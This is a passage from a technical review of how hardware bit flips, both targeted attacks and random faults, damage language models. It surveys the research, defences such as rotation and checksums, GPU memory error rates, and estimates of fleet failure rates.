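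The range limit probably excludes many more harmful flips, since it rules out nearly every flip of the highest exponent bit, which caused most of the damage in image classifiers. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipped that bit in three language models that write out their reasoning. One targeted flip in the first five layers reduced each model's accuracy on mathematics problems to 0%. Flipping the bit in a randomly chosen weight was often very destructive too, and in one run it reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy to 6%.

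One run does not establish a rate. But if even 1% of the roughly seven billion weights in Qwen2.5-7B had a critical highest exponent bit, the model would have about 70 million critical bits in BF16, compared with the eight that the range-limited search found on each task. Random single flips by Huang and colleagues lowered average programming scores by about a tenth, which is also consistent with many critical bits if the models used 16-bit weights. One flip in 16 would then hit the highest exponent bit, and if most of those flips were fatal, a loss of roughly this size would be unsurprising.

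### Sign flips in language models

In *How Vulnerable are Large Language Models (LLMs) against Adversarial Bit-Flip Attacks?*, Almalky, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied an attack designed for image classifiers to language models, and their results suggested that the models tolerate bit flips well. According to Guo and colleagues, the attack flipped only sign bits, and Qwen-1.8B still scored 94% on SST-2 after 500 flips. When Guo and colleagues allowed flips in other bits of the same model, one flip reduced the score to zero. The earlier result is therefore evidence about sign bits, and perhaps about one search method, more than about the model's overall tolerance of bit flips.

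Galil and colleagues show that sign bits can matter too, using a ranking that requires no data. It extends the straight-line estimate by one term:

ΔL ≈ g × Δw + ½ × H × (Δw)²

H measures how sharply the loss curves as the weight changes. In a fully trained model, g is close to zero, so the second term dominates. A sign flip changes a weight w by −2w, which makes the estimate 2Hw². If H is about the same for every weight in a layer, the most damaging sign flip is in the weight with the largest magnitude, which anyone can find by reading the stored numbers. A refined version of this method adds gradient information from one pass on random input.

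| Model | Undamaged accuracy | Flips chosen by size alone | Flips chosen with one pass | Random sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 2 → 0% | 1 → 22%, 4 → 0% | 27 → 70% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 14 → 0% | 4 → 4% | 100 → 80% |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 32 → 0% | 17 → 0% | 100 → 92% |

*Number of sign flips and the resulting accuracy on 50 mathematics problems.*

The sample of 50 problems is small, but the difference between chosen and random flips is too large to be due to sampling. The differences between models are just as large. Qwen3-30B-A3B loses more than two-thirds of its accuracy after one sign flip, which makes that bit a single point of failure under the 10% criterion Hong and colleagues used for image classifiers. The other two models collapse only after several sign flips, which is closer to the tolerance the earlier study found.

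The two sign flips that reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy to zero were in the down-projections of two different experts, in layers 1 and 3. These are probably two of the three super experts that Su and colleagues identified. Flipping a weight's sign changes its contribution by twice as much as deleting it. For example, if an input of 1,000 is multiplied by a weight of 0.75, deleting the weight changes the product from 750 to 0, while flipping its sign changes the product to −750. The damaged model repeated "I'm going to help you with the solution" without giving a solution.

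### How a large activation amplifies an error

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) first tested random faults by storing the weights of OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, in INT8 and flipping each bit with a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴. In most of the 500 trials, perplexity stayed near the fault-free value of about 25. In 26 trials it passed 100, the threshold they set for failure, and in the worst trial it reached 6,442.

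Each trial flips about 200,000 bits, so a failure could have been the combined effect of many small errors. To test this, Liu and Chen narrowed down the faults in some of the failed trials and replayed individual flips in an otherwise undamaged model. Single flips reproduced the collapse. The weights involved all took their input from the same activation channel. Its values reached about 6, about 30 times larger than those of the surrounding channels, which mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2.

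The size of the input matters because a layer multiplies it by the weight. If a flip changes one weight by ΔW, the output changes by

Δy = x × ΔW

In the earlier INT8 example, flipping the top bit changed the weight by 0.64. With an input of 0.2, the output is wrong by 0.128, which the rest of the model can probably absorb. With an input of 6, the same flip causes an error of 3.84.

Liu and Chen confirmed one such flip in each of three models. All three were in the top bit of an INT8 weight:

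| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after one flip | Rank of the input channel by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 25.17 | 2,480 | 2nd of 768 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.18 | 21,800 | 1st of 4,096 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.13 | 428,000 | 1st of 3,584 |

None of these weights is in a down-projection, where Yu and colleagues found all their super weights. A super weight produces a very large activation, whereas these weights take one as input. They may have been small and unimportant before the flip, in which case deleting them would not have shown that they were vulnerable.

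Three confirmed cases are too few to show that every critical bit works this way, and the equation describes only the first layer that the error reaches. Almalky and colleagues provide some independent support, because their search uses the same idea. They pick the layer that most changes the spread of the activations, then rank its weights by their size times the size of their inputs. In the INT8 version of Llama 2 7B, the first flip chosen this way ruined the model, but up to 100 random flips in the same layer had no effect.

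### Estimating how rare critical bits are

The random trials allow a rough estimate of how many critical bits a model has. The INT8 weights of OPT-125M take up 0.0794 GiB, or about 680 million bits, and each trial flips about 204,000 of them. The 500 trials together made about 102 million flips and produced 26 failures. If one critical bit caused each failure, roughly one bit in four million is critical.

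The calculation can be made slightly more exact. If a model has c critical bits and each flips with probability r, the chance that none of them flips is (1 − r)ᶜ, which is close to e^(−rc) when r is small. The share of trials that fail is then f = 1 − e^(−rc), and solving for c gives

c = −ln(1 − f) / r

For OPT-125M, f is 0.052 and r is 0.0003, so c is about 180. The size of the model does not appear in the formula, so it applies equally to the four larger models that Liu and Chen tested at the same error rate:

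| Model | Failed trials | Flips per trial | Estimated critical bits | Share of all bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 26 of 500 | 204,000 | 180 | 1 in 4 million |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 of 1,000 | 859,000 | 7 | 1 in 430 million |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 of 1,000 | 2.3 million | 3 | 1 in 2 billion |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 of 1,000 | 15.5 million | 3 | 1 in 16 billion |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 of 1,000 | 15.7 million | 115 | 1 in 450 million |

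*The last two columns are estimates derived from Liu and Chen's failure rates.*

The estimate for OPT-125M rests on 26 failures, so the true figure could, by chance alone, lie between about one in three million and one in six million. The estimates for the two Llama models each rest on a single failed trial and indicate little more than the order of magnitude. All of these estimates are too high if some failures came from several flips acting together. Liu and Chen ruled that out only for the trials they traced.

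Qwen2.5-7B failed 34 times as often as Llama 2 7B, although the two models are almost the same size. Guo and colleagues found only one or two critical bits in the INT8 weights of Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the task. The random trials suggest about a hundred such bits, but the two studies quantized the model differently and used different failure criteria.

In LeNet5, one bit in 68 was critical, and much of the difference probably comes from its 32-bit floating-point weights. The estimates here would therefore be far too optimistic for a language model stored in BF16.

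### Spreading the large activation

Liu and Chen's defence reduces the large activation that meets each weight. It uses a rotation, a table Q that mixes the channels without changing the overall length of a row of activations. Such a table satisfies QQᵀ = I, where Qᵀ is Q with its rows and columns swapped and I is the table that leaves everything unchanged. The layer's output therefore stays the same:

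xW = x(QQᵀ)W = (xQ)(QᵀW)

The developer calculates QᵀW once and stores it in place of W. When the model runs, it multiplies each row of activations by Q before using the new weights.

An invented layer with two inputs and one output shows the effect. Its inputs are 6 and 0.2 and its weights are 0.015 and 0.4, so its output is 6 × 0.015 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.17. The simplest rotation replaces two numbers a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Applying it to both pairs changes the inputs to 4.38 and 4.10 and the weights to 0.293 and −0.272. The output is still 0.17, but the largest input has fallen from 6 to 4.38.

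Repeating the step across more channels spreads the value further. Each round doubles the number of channels that share it and divides its size in each by √2. The 768 channels in OPT-125M do not divide evenly into pairs at every round, so the method handles them in groups of 512 and 256. After nine rounds, an activation of 6 contributes about 0.27 to each of 512 channels. A flip that changes a weight by 0.64 then turns that contribution into an error of about 0.17, compared with 3.84 before. (Contributions from other channels can add to this, so it is not a strict limit on the total error.)

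To save time, the method applies the full number of rounds only to the channels with the largest activations. Liu and Chen tested this choice by assigning the same amount of mixing to channels at random. After 100 targeted flips, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 5.31 with the activation-based assignment and about 181,000 with the random one.

### Robustness and speed

In 1,000 random trials on each of four models, the rotated versions never failed:

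| Model | Failures without rotation | Highest perplexity without rotation | Failures with rotation | Highest perplexity with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 226 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 153 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 934 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 32,500 | 0 | 8.4 |

For three of the models, the fall from one or two failures to none could easily be due to chance. The highest perplexities are better evidence, because they show that no rotated model came close to failing. OPT-125M, the model in which the problem was first found, was not part of this comparison.

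Liu and Chen caution that some risk may remain even after 1,000 trials without a failure. By the 3/n rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At this error rate, that would correspond to about ten remaining critical bits, any one of which would be enough for an attacker.

They also ran a targeted search, separately for each defence, that uses gradients to add one flip at a time. The eight unprotected models exceeded a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. With rotation, OPT-125M failed at 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B at 99, while the other six had not failed after 100. However, the search needed at least two flips even in the three unprotected models where Liu and Chen had confirmed that one was enough, so it could also have missed single points of failure in the rotated models.

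A further test measured how many bits an attacker who knew the rotation would have to change to recreate one of the three confirmed faults. The count was 1,906 in OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in Llama 2 7B. These counts show how widely the rotation spreads a particular fault, but an attack using a different fault might need fewer changes.

With the defence, processing a prompt on an Nvidia H200 GPU took 5.2% to 14.1% longer and generating a token took 0.5% to 9.8% longer, depending on the model. The defence added less than 0.6% to storage. QuaRot, an existing rotation method intended to improve quantization, also prevented every failure in the random trials, but it made prompt processing 14% to 68% slower. It was less effective in the targeted search on the three smallest models.

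A defence that only detects errors can itself do harm. RADAR stores a short checksum for every group of 512 weights and suppresses any group that fails the check. RADAR failed in every random trial on all four models. At this error rate, about 70% of groups contain at least one flip, and suppressing a whole group because of one or two flips removes hundreds of good weights. RADAR may work much better when faults are rare, as they normally are.

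### Faults that rotation does not cover

Rotation works for INT8 weights because a bit flip can change them only by a limited amount. It would do little against a flip in the highest exponent bit of a BF16 weight, because dividing the input by about 23, as in the OPT-125M example, hardly offsets multiplying the weight by 2¹²⁸.

Even in an INT8 model, Liu and Chen protect only the large weight tables, leaving embeddings, normalization weights and scale factors exposed. This gap is serious because Guo and colleagues found that no single flip they tried in Gemma3-12B's INT8 weights made the model fail, but one flip did once the search included its floating-point parameters.

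The rotation also adds data that a bit flip could corrupt. For each protected table, the model stores the order of the channels, the amount of mixing and a set of signs. Liu and Chen assume that this data is free of faults, but a flip in the stored order could send an activation to the wrong place every time the model runs. A careful designer would therefore give these few bytes their own error-correcting code.

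Galil and colleagues propose protecting only the most dangerous weights, with spare copies or an error-correcting code. They tested this on image classifiers against an attacker who could flip up to ten bits. Protecting about 1% of the weights reduced ResNet50's average relative loss of accuracy from 94% to 1%. MobileNet-V2 still lost 44% of its accuracy, although they write that this level of protection stops the attack on every model they tried. In language models, weights that become dangerous only after a flip would also need protection, and ranking weights by size could miss them.

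*SANAI* (2026) corrects the weights before the model uses them, so it doesn't need to reduce an error's effect. It embeds an error-correcting code in the weights themselves, and one version can repair up to four flips in each block of 24 weights. In its tests on language models, the code undid every attack found by an earlier search method and restored exactly the fault-free results.

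## Random hardware faults in running language models

A particle strike or a failing circuit can hit any bit in a model, whereas an attacker looks for the most damaging one. The danger from random faults therefore depends on how often a fault spoils the model's output, which fault injection measures, and how often faults occur, for which the error logs of large computer centres give partial evidence.

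### Crashes and silent errors

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into the instructions a GPU executes while running a language model. An instruction reads its inputs from registers, which are small storage locations inside the processor. The injection tool picks an executed instruction at random, flips one bit in one of that instruction's input registers, and lets the program continue. Registers hold memory addresses as well as the model's numbers, so this test can produce crashes that a test on weights alone would miss.

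Chai and colleagues studied six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights on an Nvidia A100 and distinguished three outcomes of a fault. A masked fault leaves the output unchanged, a detected unrecoverable error stops the program, and a silent error changes at least one token without warning.

In 4,000 runs per model, with one to eight faults per run, the average share of abnormal outcomes rose from 21.7% with one fault to 85.6% with eight. Independent faults would produce almost exactly this increase:

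1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ = 0.859

The eight-fault result therefore adds little to the one-fault result, and eight flips during a single request would be extraordinary in normal service.

Most of the abnormal outcomes were crashes. In a separate test with one fault per run and 3,000 runs per model, Chai and colleagues observed 200 silent errors. If that is the total for all six models, only 1.1% of faults caused a silent error. Their tests of individual bit positions, with 500 runs each, support this reading:

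| Bit flipped in a 32-bit register | Share of runs that crashed | Share with a silent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 12 | 17% on average | below 1% |
| 16 to 28 | 17–33% | 0.3–1.15% |
| 30, the highest exponent bit | 18–30% | up to 24% |

More than 90% of the crashes had an identifiable cause, such as an invalid memory address or a nonexistent register number. Even flipping the lowest bit caused a crash in 26% of runs, probably because this makes an address odd, and the hardware cannot read a 16-bit or 32-bit number from an odd address.

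Wrong numbers caused 89% of the silent errors. In one case, a flip in the highest exponent bit changed a register from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷, just as it would have changed a stored weight. The other 11% came from wrong but valid addresses, which could, for example, make the GPU write a correct result to the wrong place.

A crash may lose the user's request and require a restart, but the operator knows it happened. Silent errors are rarer and harder to handle. The 1.1% figure probably overstates the number of wrong answers because it counts any changed token, including a harmless synonym.

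Comparisons between tasks are weaker evidence because each task used a single question or passage. Some models still solved a GSM8K mathematics problem in about 60% of runs with eight faults, while GPT2's success rate on a passage from Wikipedia fell from 68.6% to below 10%. This difference could come from the examples chosen rather than the type of task.

All of these tests flip isolated bits, but real defects can cause more complex errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU for three million simulator-hours. It describes patterns in which several bits flip together and errors line up across a warp, a group of threads that run in step.

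### Faults in computation and in stored weights

Huang and colleagues compared these two kinds of fault on 13 tasks in FP16, with ten random injections per question. The models always chose the most probable token, so a run without a fault gave the same answer every time. Each fault was injected while the model was processing the prompt, generating the first token, or generating a later token.

| Fault | BoolQ | GSM8K | HumanEval |
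|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.71% | 61.22% | 42.43% |
| Activation, while reading the prompt | 82.81% | 60.39% | 40.18% |
| Activation, at the first token | 79.47% | 59.97% | 38.48% |
| Activation, at a later token | 83.71% | 60.47% | 41.99% |
| Weight, while reading the prompt | 82.05% | 59.29% | 38.23% |
| Weight, at the first token | 83.12% | 59.02% | 37.43% |
| Weight, at a later token | 83.71% | 60.23% | 41.85% |

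*Average accuracy of three models.*

BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, so the first token is the answer and a later fault has no effect. On the mathematics and programming tasks, a flipped weight did more harm than a flipped activation at every stage, because the wrong weight affects all the tokens that follow. The row for a weight fault while reading the prompt applies to a server that has been running with a damaged weight for days, since the fault is present from the start of every request.

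Between stages, the model keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens in a memory area called the KV cache. Random flips there lowered accuracy on ARC by only 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between layers. In Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy was 82.5% with flips in layer 8's cache and 73.3% with flips in layer 9's. A flip in the cache disappears when the conversation ends.

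Studies disagree about which layers are most sensitive. Huang and colleagues found that errors in activations did the most harm in the last three or four layers, where few later layers remain to dampen them. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *ReaLM* that earlier layers were more vulnerable. Chai and colleagues found that the final output table was the most sensitive component in all six of their models, but that nearly 30% of errors in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B also changed the output. Which layers are most sensitive probably depends on the model and the kind of fault.

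A mixture-of-experts model tolerated weight faults better than a dense model from the same series. On ARC, bit flips during prompt processing lowered the score of Phi-3.5-MoE by 0.66 points and that of Phi-3.5-mini by 1.38 points. Only 20–30% of the experts were active, so many flips hit weights the model was not using. A fault in the router can do severe damage, but the router holds less than 0.1% of the weights.

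The scores also allow a rough estimate of how often a flipped FP16 weight ruins an answer. Suppose that a share s of flips reduces the model to guessing and all other flips do nothing. Then

s = (score without faults − score with faults) / (score without faults − score from guessing)

For BoolQ, this gives (83.71 − 82.05) / (83.71 − 50), or 4.9%, and the same calculation gives 2.7% for ARC, 3.2% for GSM8K and 9.9% for HumanEval. These results are close to the 6.25% of flips that hit the highest exponent bit, which supports the earlier suggestion that many of those flips are fatal. Huang and colleagues do not report this estimate, but their tests of bit positions agree with it. On BoolQ, Phi's accuracy was 62.8% when the flip hit the highest exponent bit and at least 80% for every other position.

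They rank quantized integers as the most resilient number format, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. This order is consistent with the largest change that a single bit flip can make to a weight in each format, and it suggests that the FP16 estimate does not overstate the vulnerability of BF16.

### What a damaged model writes

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, looked at how the answers go wrong. They flipped random bits in the parameters of reasoning models, tested on competition mathematics, and of programming models. The share of flipped bits, called the bit error rate, ranged from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴, with ten trials at each setting. They sorted the bad answers into four types:

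- Logical corruption is readable text with contradictions, wrong derivations or loops.
- Language drift is a switch between languages, such as English and Chinese.
- Premature termination is an answer that stops before the reasoning is complete.
- Token corruption is a string of meaningless or repeated tokens.

At low error rates, most bad answers were logically corrupt. In mathematics, language drift and premature termination appeared at intermediate rates, and token corruption dominated at high rates. The programming models changed more abruptly, and above an error rate of 10⁻⁹, all of their corrupted answers were cases of token corruption.

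At the low end of this range, an error rate of 10⁻¹² flips an average of 0.13 bits per trial in a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights. Most trials would then contain no fault, so some of the "logical corruption" may be the ordinary mistakes of an undamaged model. At 10⁻⁹ the average is 128 flips, enough to attribute a collapse to the faults but far more than a server is likely to accumulate.

Wen and colleagues also report that some larger models degrade at lower error rates than smaller ones. Size partly explains this, since at a fixed error rate an 8-billion-weight model receives more than five times as many flips as a 1.5-billion-weight model. The table of token embeddings, which turns each input token into a row of numbers, withstood much higher error rates than the attention and feed-forward weights. Processing a prompt uses only the rows for the tokens it contains, so most flips in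 that table are never read.

### The parameter vulnerability factor

Designers need to know which weights deserve the best protection. Jiao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *PVF*, propose a measure that Meta used in designing its own AI chip. The parameter vulnerability factor is the probability that corruption in a given parameter, or group of parameters, makes the model's output incorrect. To measure it for a table of weights, they flip a random bit in the table, run the model on an input, and repeat this N times with different bits and inputs. If D outputs that would have been correct are now wrong, then

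PVF = D / N

The main example is a recommendation model with FP32 weights that predicts whether a user will click on something. Each result comes from a million fault injections. A single bit flip in the top layers, which produce the prediction, had a PVF of 0.4%. For most of the embedding tables, which hold a row for each category of user or item, the PVF was below 0.0001%, because a request reads very few of their rows. With 128 flips at once, the PVF of the top layers was about 40%, which again is what independent faults would give (1 − 0.996¹²⁸ = 0.40).

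PVF is calculated as if a bit flip has already hit the chosen layer or table, so it doesn't account for how likely that is. In LeNet, the first layer had the highest PVF, but a random fault seldom lands there because it has only 150 weights. Multiplying PVF by the number of parameters corrects for this. The recommendation model's top layers have a PVF of 0.4% and about 320,000 parameters, which gives 1,280. The embedding tables have a PVF of at most 0.0001% and about 540 million parameters, which gives at most 540. The embedding tables therefore contribute less than half as much risk as the top layers, despite having almost 1,700 times as many parameters.

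PVF can also help engineers decide which weights in a language model to protect. In a small version of BERT, an older text model, Jiao and colleagues found that the value weights used in attention had a higher PVF than the query and key weights in every layer. A function squeezes the query and key results into the range from 0 to 1, which limits many errors, while the value results go almost directly to the output.

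However, a PVF of 3% could mean either that 3% of the bits ruin every answer or that every bit ruins 3% of the answers. The difference hardly matters for a computation fault that affects a single request, but it matters a great deal for a stored weight. In the first case, a flip usually has no effect but occasionally makes the model fail completely, while in the second, every flip makes the model slightly worse. The damage is concentrated in the highest exponent bit, which suggests that floating-point models are closer to the first case. The share s estimated above has the same ambiguity, so it is only a proxy for the share of critical bits.

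### Checking a matrix product with a checksum

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices of activations A by weights W to get Y = AW. A checksum can test such a product without repeating the full multiplication, because the column sums of A, multiplied by W, must equal the column sums of Y.

Suppose that A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and W has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product Y then has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its column sums are 62 and 72. The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and multiplying them by W gives

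(4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8) = (62, 72)

The two results match. If a fault in the processor changes 43 to 51, the first column of Y adds up to 70 instead of 62, and the mismatch reveals the error.

This check does not detect a wrong weight in memory. If a flip changes the 5 in W to 13, the first column of Y adds up to 94, but the checksum prediction is also 4 × 13 + 6 × 7 = 94, because both calculations use the same wrong number. To catch the flip, the operator must store the row sums of W, here 11 and 15, while the weights are correct. The first row of Y should then add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, but with the damaged weight it adds up to 49.

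Xie and colleagues rely on error-correcting codes to protect memory and use checksums only to detect errors in calculation. They argue that recalculating after every mismatch wastes energy, since a language model tolerates many small errors. Their design, ReaLM, ignores mismatches below a certain size, counts the others, and recalculates only if the count exceeds a limit. The size threshold falls as the total mismatch rises. They used error-injection tests to set these limits so that perplexity rises by no more than 0.3 or accuracy falls by no more than 0.5%.

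ReaLM is meant to let a chip run at a lower voltage, which saves energy but causes more errors. At 0.72 volts instead of the normal 0.9, errors in one part of the attention calculation raised the perplexity of OPT-1.3B by 18.54. ReaLM reduced that increase to 0.29 and used 23% less energy than earlier methods. Its extra circuits added 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power. These figures come from design software and simulated errors, not from a manufactured chip.

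The savings were only 2–3% for the attention output and the down-projection. The model normalizes the results of both, rescaling each row by the spread of its values. One huge error inflates the spread and shrinks all the correct values in the row, so ReaLM can't leave it uncorrected. Chai and colleagues found normalization to be the least sensitive component, but they measured errors that arose inside it. Xie and colleagues measured large errors that entered it from the preceding step.

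ReaLM does not cover the separate circuits that accelerators usually use to multiply a vector by a matrix. Ordinary chatbot use requires this operation at each step when a server generates text for one user at a time. Processing several users' requests together avoids the problem.

Huang and colleagues propose a software version that checks only matrix products whose output is no wider than their input, such as the down-projection. In their tests, it prevented 80–90% of the accuracy loss while checking about 31% of the matrix computation. They estimated the added computation by counting operations, so the actual slowdown could be larger.

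They also suggest generating the first token twice and starting again if the two differ. This caught 82% of the harmful computation faults and made users wait 3.4% longer for the first token. Like the simple checksum, it would miss a damaged weight, because both attempts would use that weight and probably produce the same wrong token.

### Memory errors in working GPUs

The best evidence on fault rates comes from machines in service. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analysed the logs of Delta, an American supercomputer with 448 A100 and 608 H100 GPUs. They counted uncorrectable memory errors, meaning either two wrong bits at once or repeated single-bit errors at the same address.

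| GPU | Memory | GPU-hours observed | Uncorrectable errors | GPU-hours per error | FIT per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 40 GB | 9.6 million | 34 | 282,000 | 3,500 |
| H100 | 96 GB | 2.1 million | 24 | 89,000 | 11,300 |

*The last column is a conversion of their figures.*

An H100 therefore has such an error about once every ten years, and a fleet of 10,000 has one about every nine hours. Per gigabyte, the H100's average time between errors was only 24% shorter than the A100's, and so few errors were recorded that this difference could easily be due to chance. Most of the gap in errors per GPU comes from the H100's larger memory.

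The hardware detects these errors, so they usually end the program instead of causing a wrong answer. In one case on Delta, two wrong bits stopped a user's job, and it took 19 hours to return the machine to service.

*Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) covers a larger record, with 10,693 A100s in three supercomputers and 67.77 million GPU-hours. But error logs contain only what the hardware detected and reported. Delta's logs also omit individual single-bit errors, because the memory corrects them automatically. The logs therefore give neither the total number of bit flips nor the number that went undetected.

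Laboratories can measure the total number of errors from particle strikes by placing memory in a neutron beam, which delivers years' worth of strikes in hours. *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* tested the memory of a data-centre GPU this way and found that the beam had damaged some cells, causing further errors that would not occur in normal use. It also describes errors in several bits at once as a growing share of the total, which is a problem for simple error-correcting codes because they can repair only one wrong bit.

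Wen and colleagues list bit error rates for real hardware, such as 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for protected memory in data centres. These rates measure the share of bits that are wrong but specify no period of time, so they cannot be used to determine how often new flips occur.

### Silent corruption during training

Training runs provide most of the public evidence on silent calculation errors, because they keep thousands of GPUs working on one task for weeks. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, such errors caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024. The six cases in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s amount to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or roughly 290 FIT per GPU. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere between about 100 and 630 FIT, and the count excludes any undetected corruption.

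*TrainSDC* (2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent corruption could affect training every one to two weeks. This interval is similar to the nine days in Meta's figures, but it cannot be converted to a rate per chip without the number of chips.

These rates may not apply equally to every GPU. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studied real machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, and attributes most silent corruption in large training runs to hidden hardware defects that produce wrong results only under certain conditions or after enough wear. A few bad machines could then cause most of the errors, and each would keep producing them until the operator removed it. Xie and colleagues set permanent faults aside as relatively easy to detect, which seems too optimistic for defects of this kind.

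An error during training can also end up in the finished weights. *TrainSDC* reports that the largest immediate errors are not always the most harmful, since some fade as training continues while others bias later updates and leave lasting damage. Every copy of the model would then contain the damage, so reloading the weights would not remove it. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* describes software that checks for suspicious updates to the weights and repeats the latest training step when it finds one. This limited the harm from injected faults in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, which are small by current standards.

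### Calculating a failure rate

For weights held in memory, the rate of silent failures is the product of four factors:

failure rate = N × r × c × u

N is the number of bits, r is the rate at which each bit flips, c is the share of bits that are critical, and u is the share of flips that escape correction and detection. A model with 8 billion BF16 weights has N = 1.28 × 10¹¹.

The flip rate r has to be an assumption, but Delta's logs set a floor. The 24 uncorrectable errors on H100s occurred over 1.6 × 10¹⁸ bit-hours, and each involved at least two single-bit errors, so r is at least 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ per hour. The true figure must be higher, since the logs omit the flips that the memory corrected. The calculation below *assumes* 10⁻¹⁵ per bit per hour, or 10⁻⁶ FIT per bit, and also shows results for rates ten times lower and ten times higher. (The earlier invented figure of 4 × 10⁻⁹ FIT per bit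 is below the floor and therefore too low for this kind of memory.)

For c, 3% is a reasonable starting point. It is near the lower end of the estimates from Huang and colleagues' FP16 scores, and it is the value c would have if the highest exponent bit were critical in half of the weights, as in the image classifiers. Without error correction, u is 1. With error correction, the value used here is 0.001, which is a guess.

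For one server at the middle flip rate, N × r is 0.000128 flips per hour, or one flip every 326 days. Multiplying by 3% gives 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ critical flips per hour, or one in 30 years. A fleet of 10,000 such servers would have one critical flip every 26 hours.

| Assumed flips per bit per hour | Any flip, one server | Critical flip, one server | Critical flip, 10,000 servers | The same fleet with error correction |
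|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 years | 300 years | 11 days | 30 years |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 326 days | 30 years | 26 hours | 3 years |
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 33 days | 3 years | 2.6 hours | 108 days |

*Average time between events for 8 billion BF16 weights, with 3% of bits critical.*

A single server without error correction might never have a critical flip during its working life, but a large fleet of them would have critical flips routinely. The middle row corresponds to about 3,800 FIT per server without error correction and 3.8 FIT with it. The rate with error correction would be below the 10 FIT limit for the most safety-critical car electronics, if a car ran such a model and had no other source of failure.

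Other faults in the same fleet would be more common. At the rate measured on Delta's H100s, detected errors in the memory that holds the weights would interrupt one of the 10,000 servers about every two days. If each server had one GPU and Meta's training figures applied, silent calculation errors would appear about every two weeks. With error correction switched on, faulty processors are therefore probably a larger source of silent errors than flipped weights. That could change if r and u were both ten times higher than assumed, because critical flips would then occur every 11 days.

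### Why the number format matters so much

The flip rate in the table varies by a factor of 100. The critical share varies far more between number formats, and the result is proportional to it. The next table uses the middle flip rate and leaves out error correction. The INT8 version of the model has half as many bits.

| Format and assumed critical share | FIT per server | Time between critical flips in 10,000 servers |
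|---|---|---|
| BF16, 3% | 3,800 | 26 hours |
| BF16, 0.06% (1% of weights have one critical bit) | 80 | 52 days |
| INT8, 1 in 4 million | 0.016 | about 700 years |
| INT8, 1 in 450 million | 0.00014 | about 80,000 years |

The two INT8 shares are the earlier estimates for OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-7B, based on Liu and Chen's random trials. Those trials counted a perplexity above 100 as failure, a more lenient criterion than one wrong answer. Part of the gap between the formats therefore comes from how failure was defined. Even if the INT8 shares were a thousand times too low, the first INT8 row would still have fewer failures than either BF16 row.

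The INT8 rows cover only the quantized weights, but INT8 models also keep some numbers in floating point. About 1 in 4 million bits in the INT8 weights is critical, which gives about 16,000 critical bits in total. One million BF16 scale factors would contain 480,000 critical bits if 3% of their bits were critical. The few numbers kept in floating point could therefore account for most of the risk in a quantized model, and protecting them would add little overhead.

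Error correction also makes the assumption of independent single flips doubtful. The code repairs single flips, so a flip that gets past it usually comes with others. In Huang and colleagues' tests on Phi, average accuracy across the 13 tasks was 61.9% with two flips in the same weight, compared with 64.0% with one. A realistic value of c is therefore somewhat higher for flips that escape correction than for random single flips.

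### How long a fault lasts

The failure rate does not measure how many answers each failure corrupts. For a flipped weight, that number depends on how soon someone reloads the weights.

If the operator reloads them every T hours, a critical flip is equally likely at any point in that interval, so it lasts for an average of T/2. The expected number of damaged servers at any moment is then

fleet failure rate × T / 2

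Using 0.038 critical flips per hour for 10,000 BF16 servers without error correction gives the following results:

| Time between reloads | Average duration of a fault | Damaged servers at any moment | With error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 30 days | 15 days | 14 | 0.014 |
| 1 year | 6 months | about 170 | 0.17 |

Reloading more often doesn't change how many critical flips occur, but it reduces the harm from each one. If a server answers one request per second, a fault that lasts 12 hours affects 43,200 answers, and one that lasts 15 days affects about 1.3 million.

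Regular test prompts can further shorten the time a fault persists, except when the damaged model still writes fluently. Checking the weights in memory every hour against a checksum calculated while they were correct would detect that damage too. Faults would then last half an hour on average, and the operator would have to reload the weights only when a check failed.

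## Bit flips in shared GPU memory

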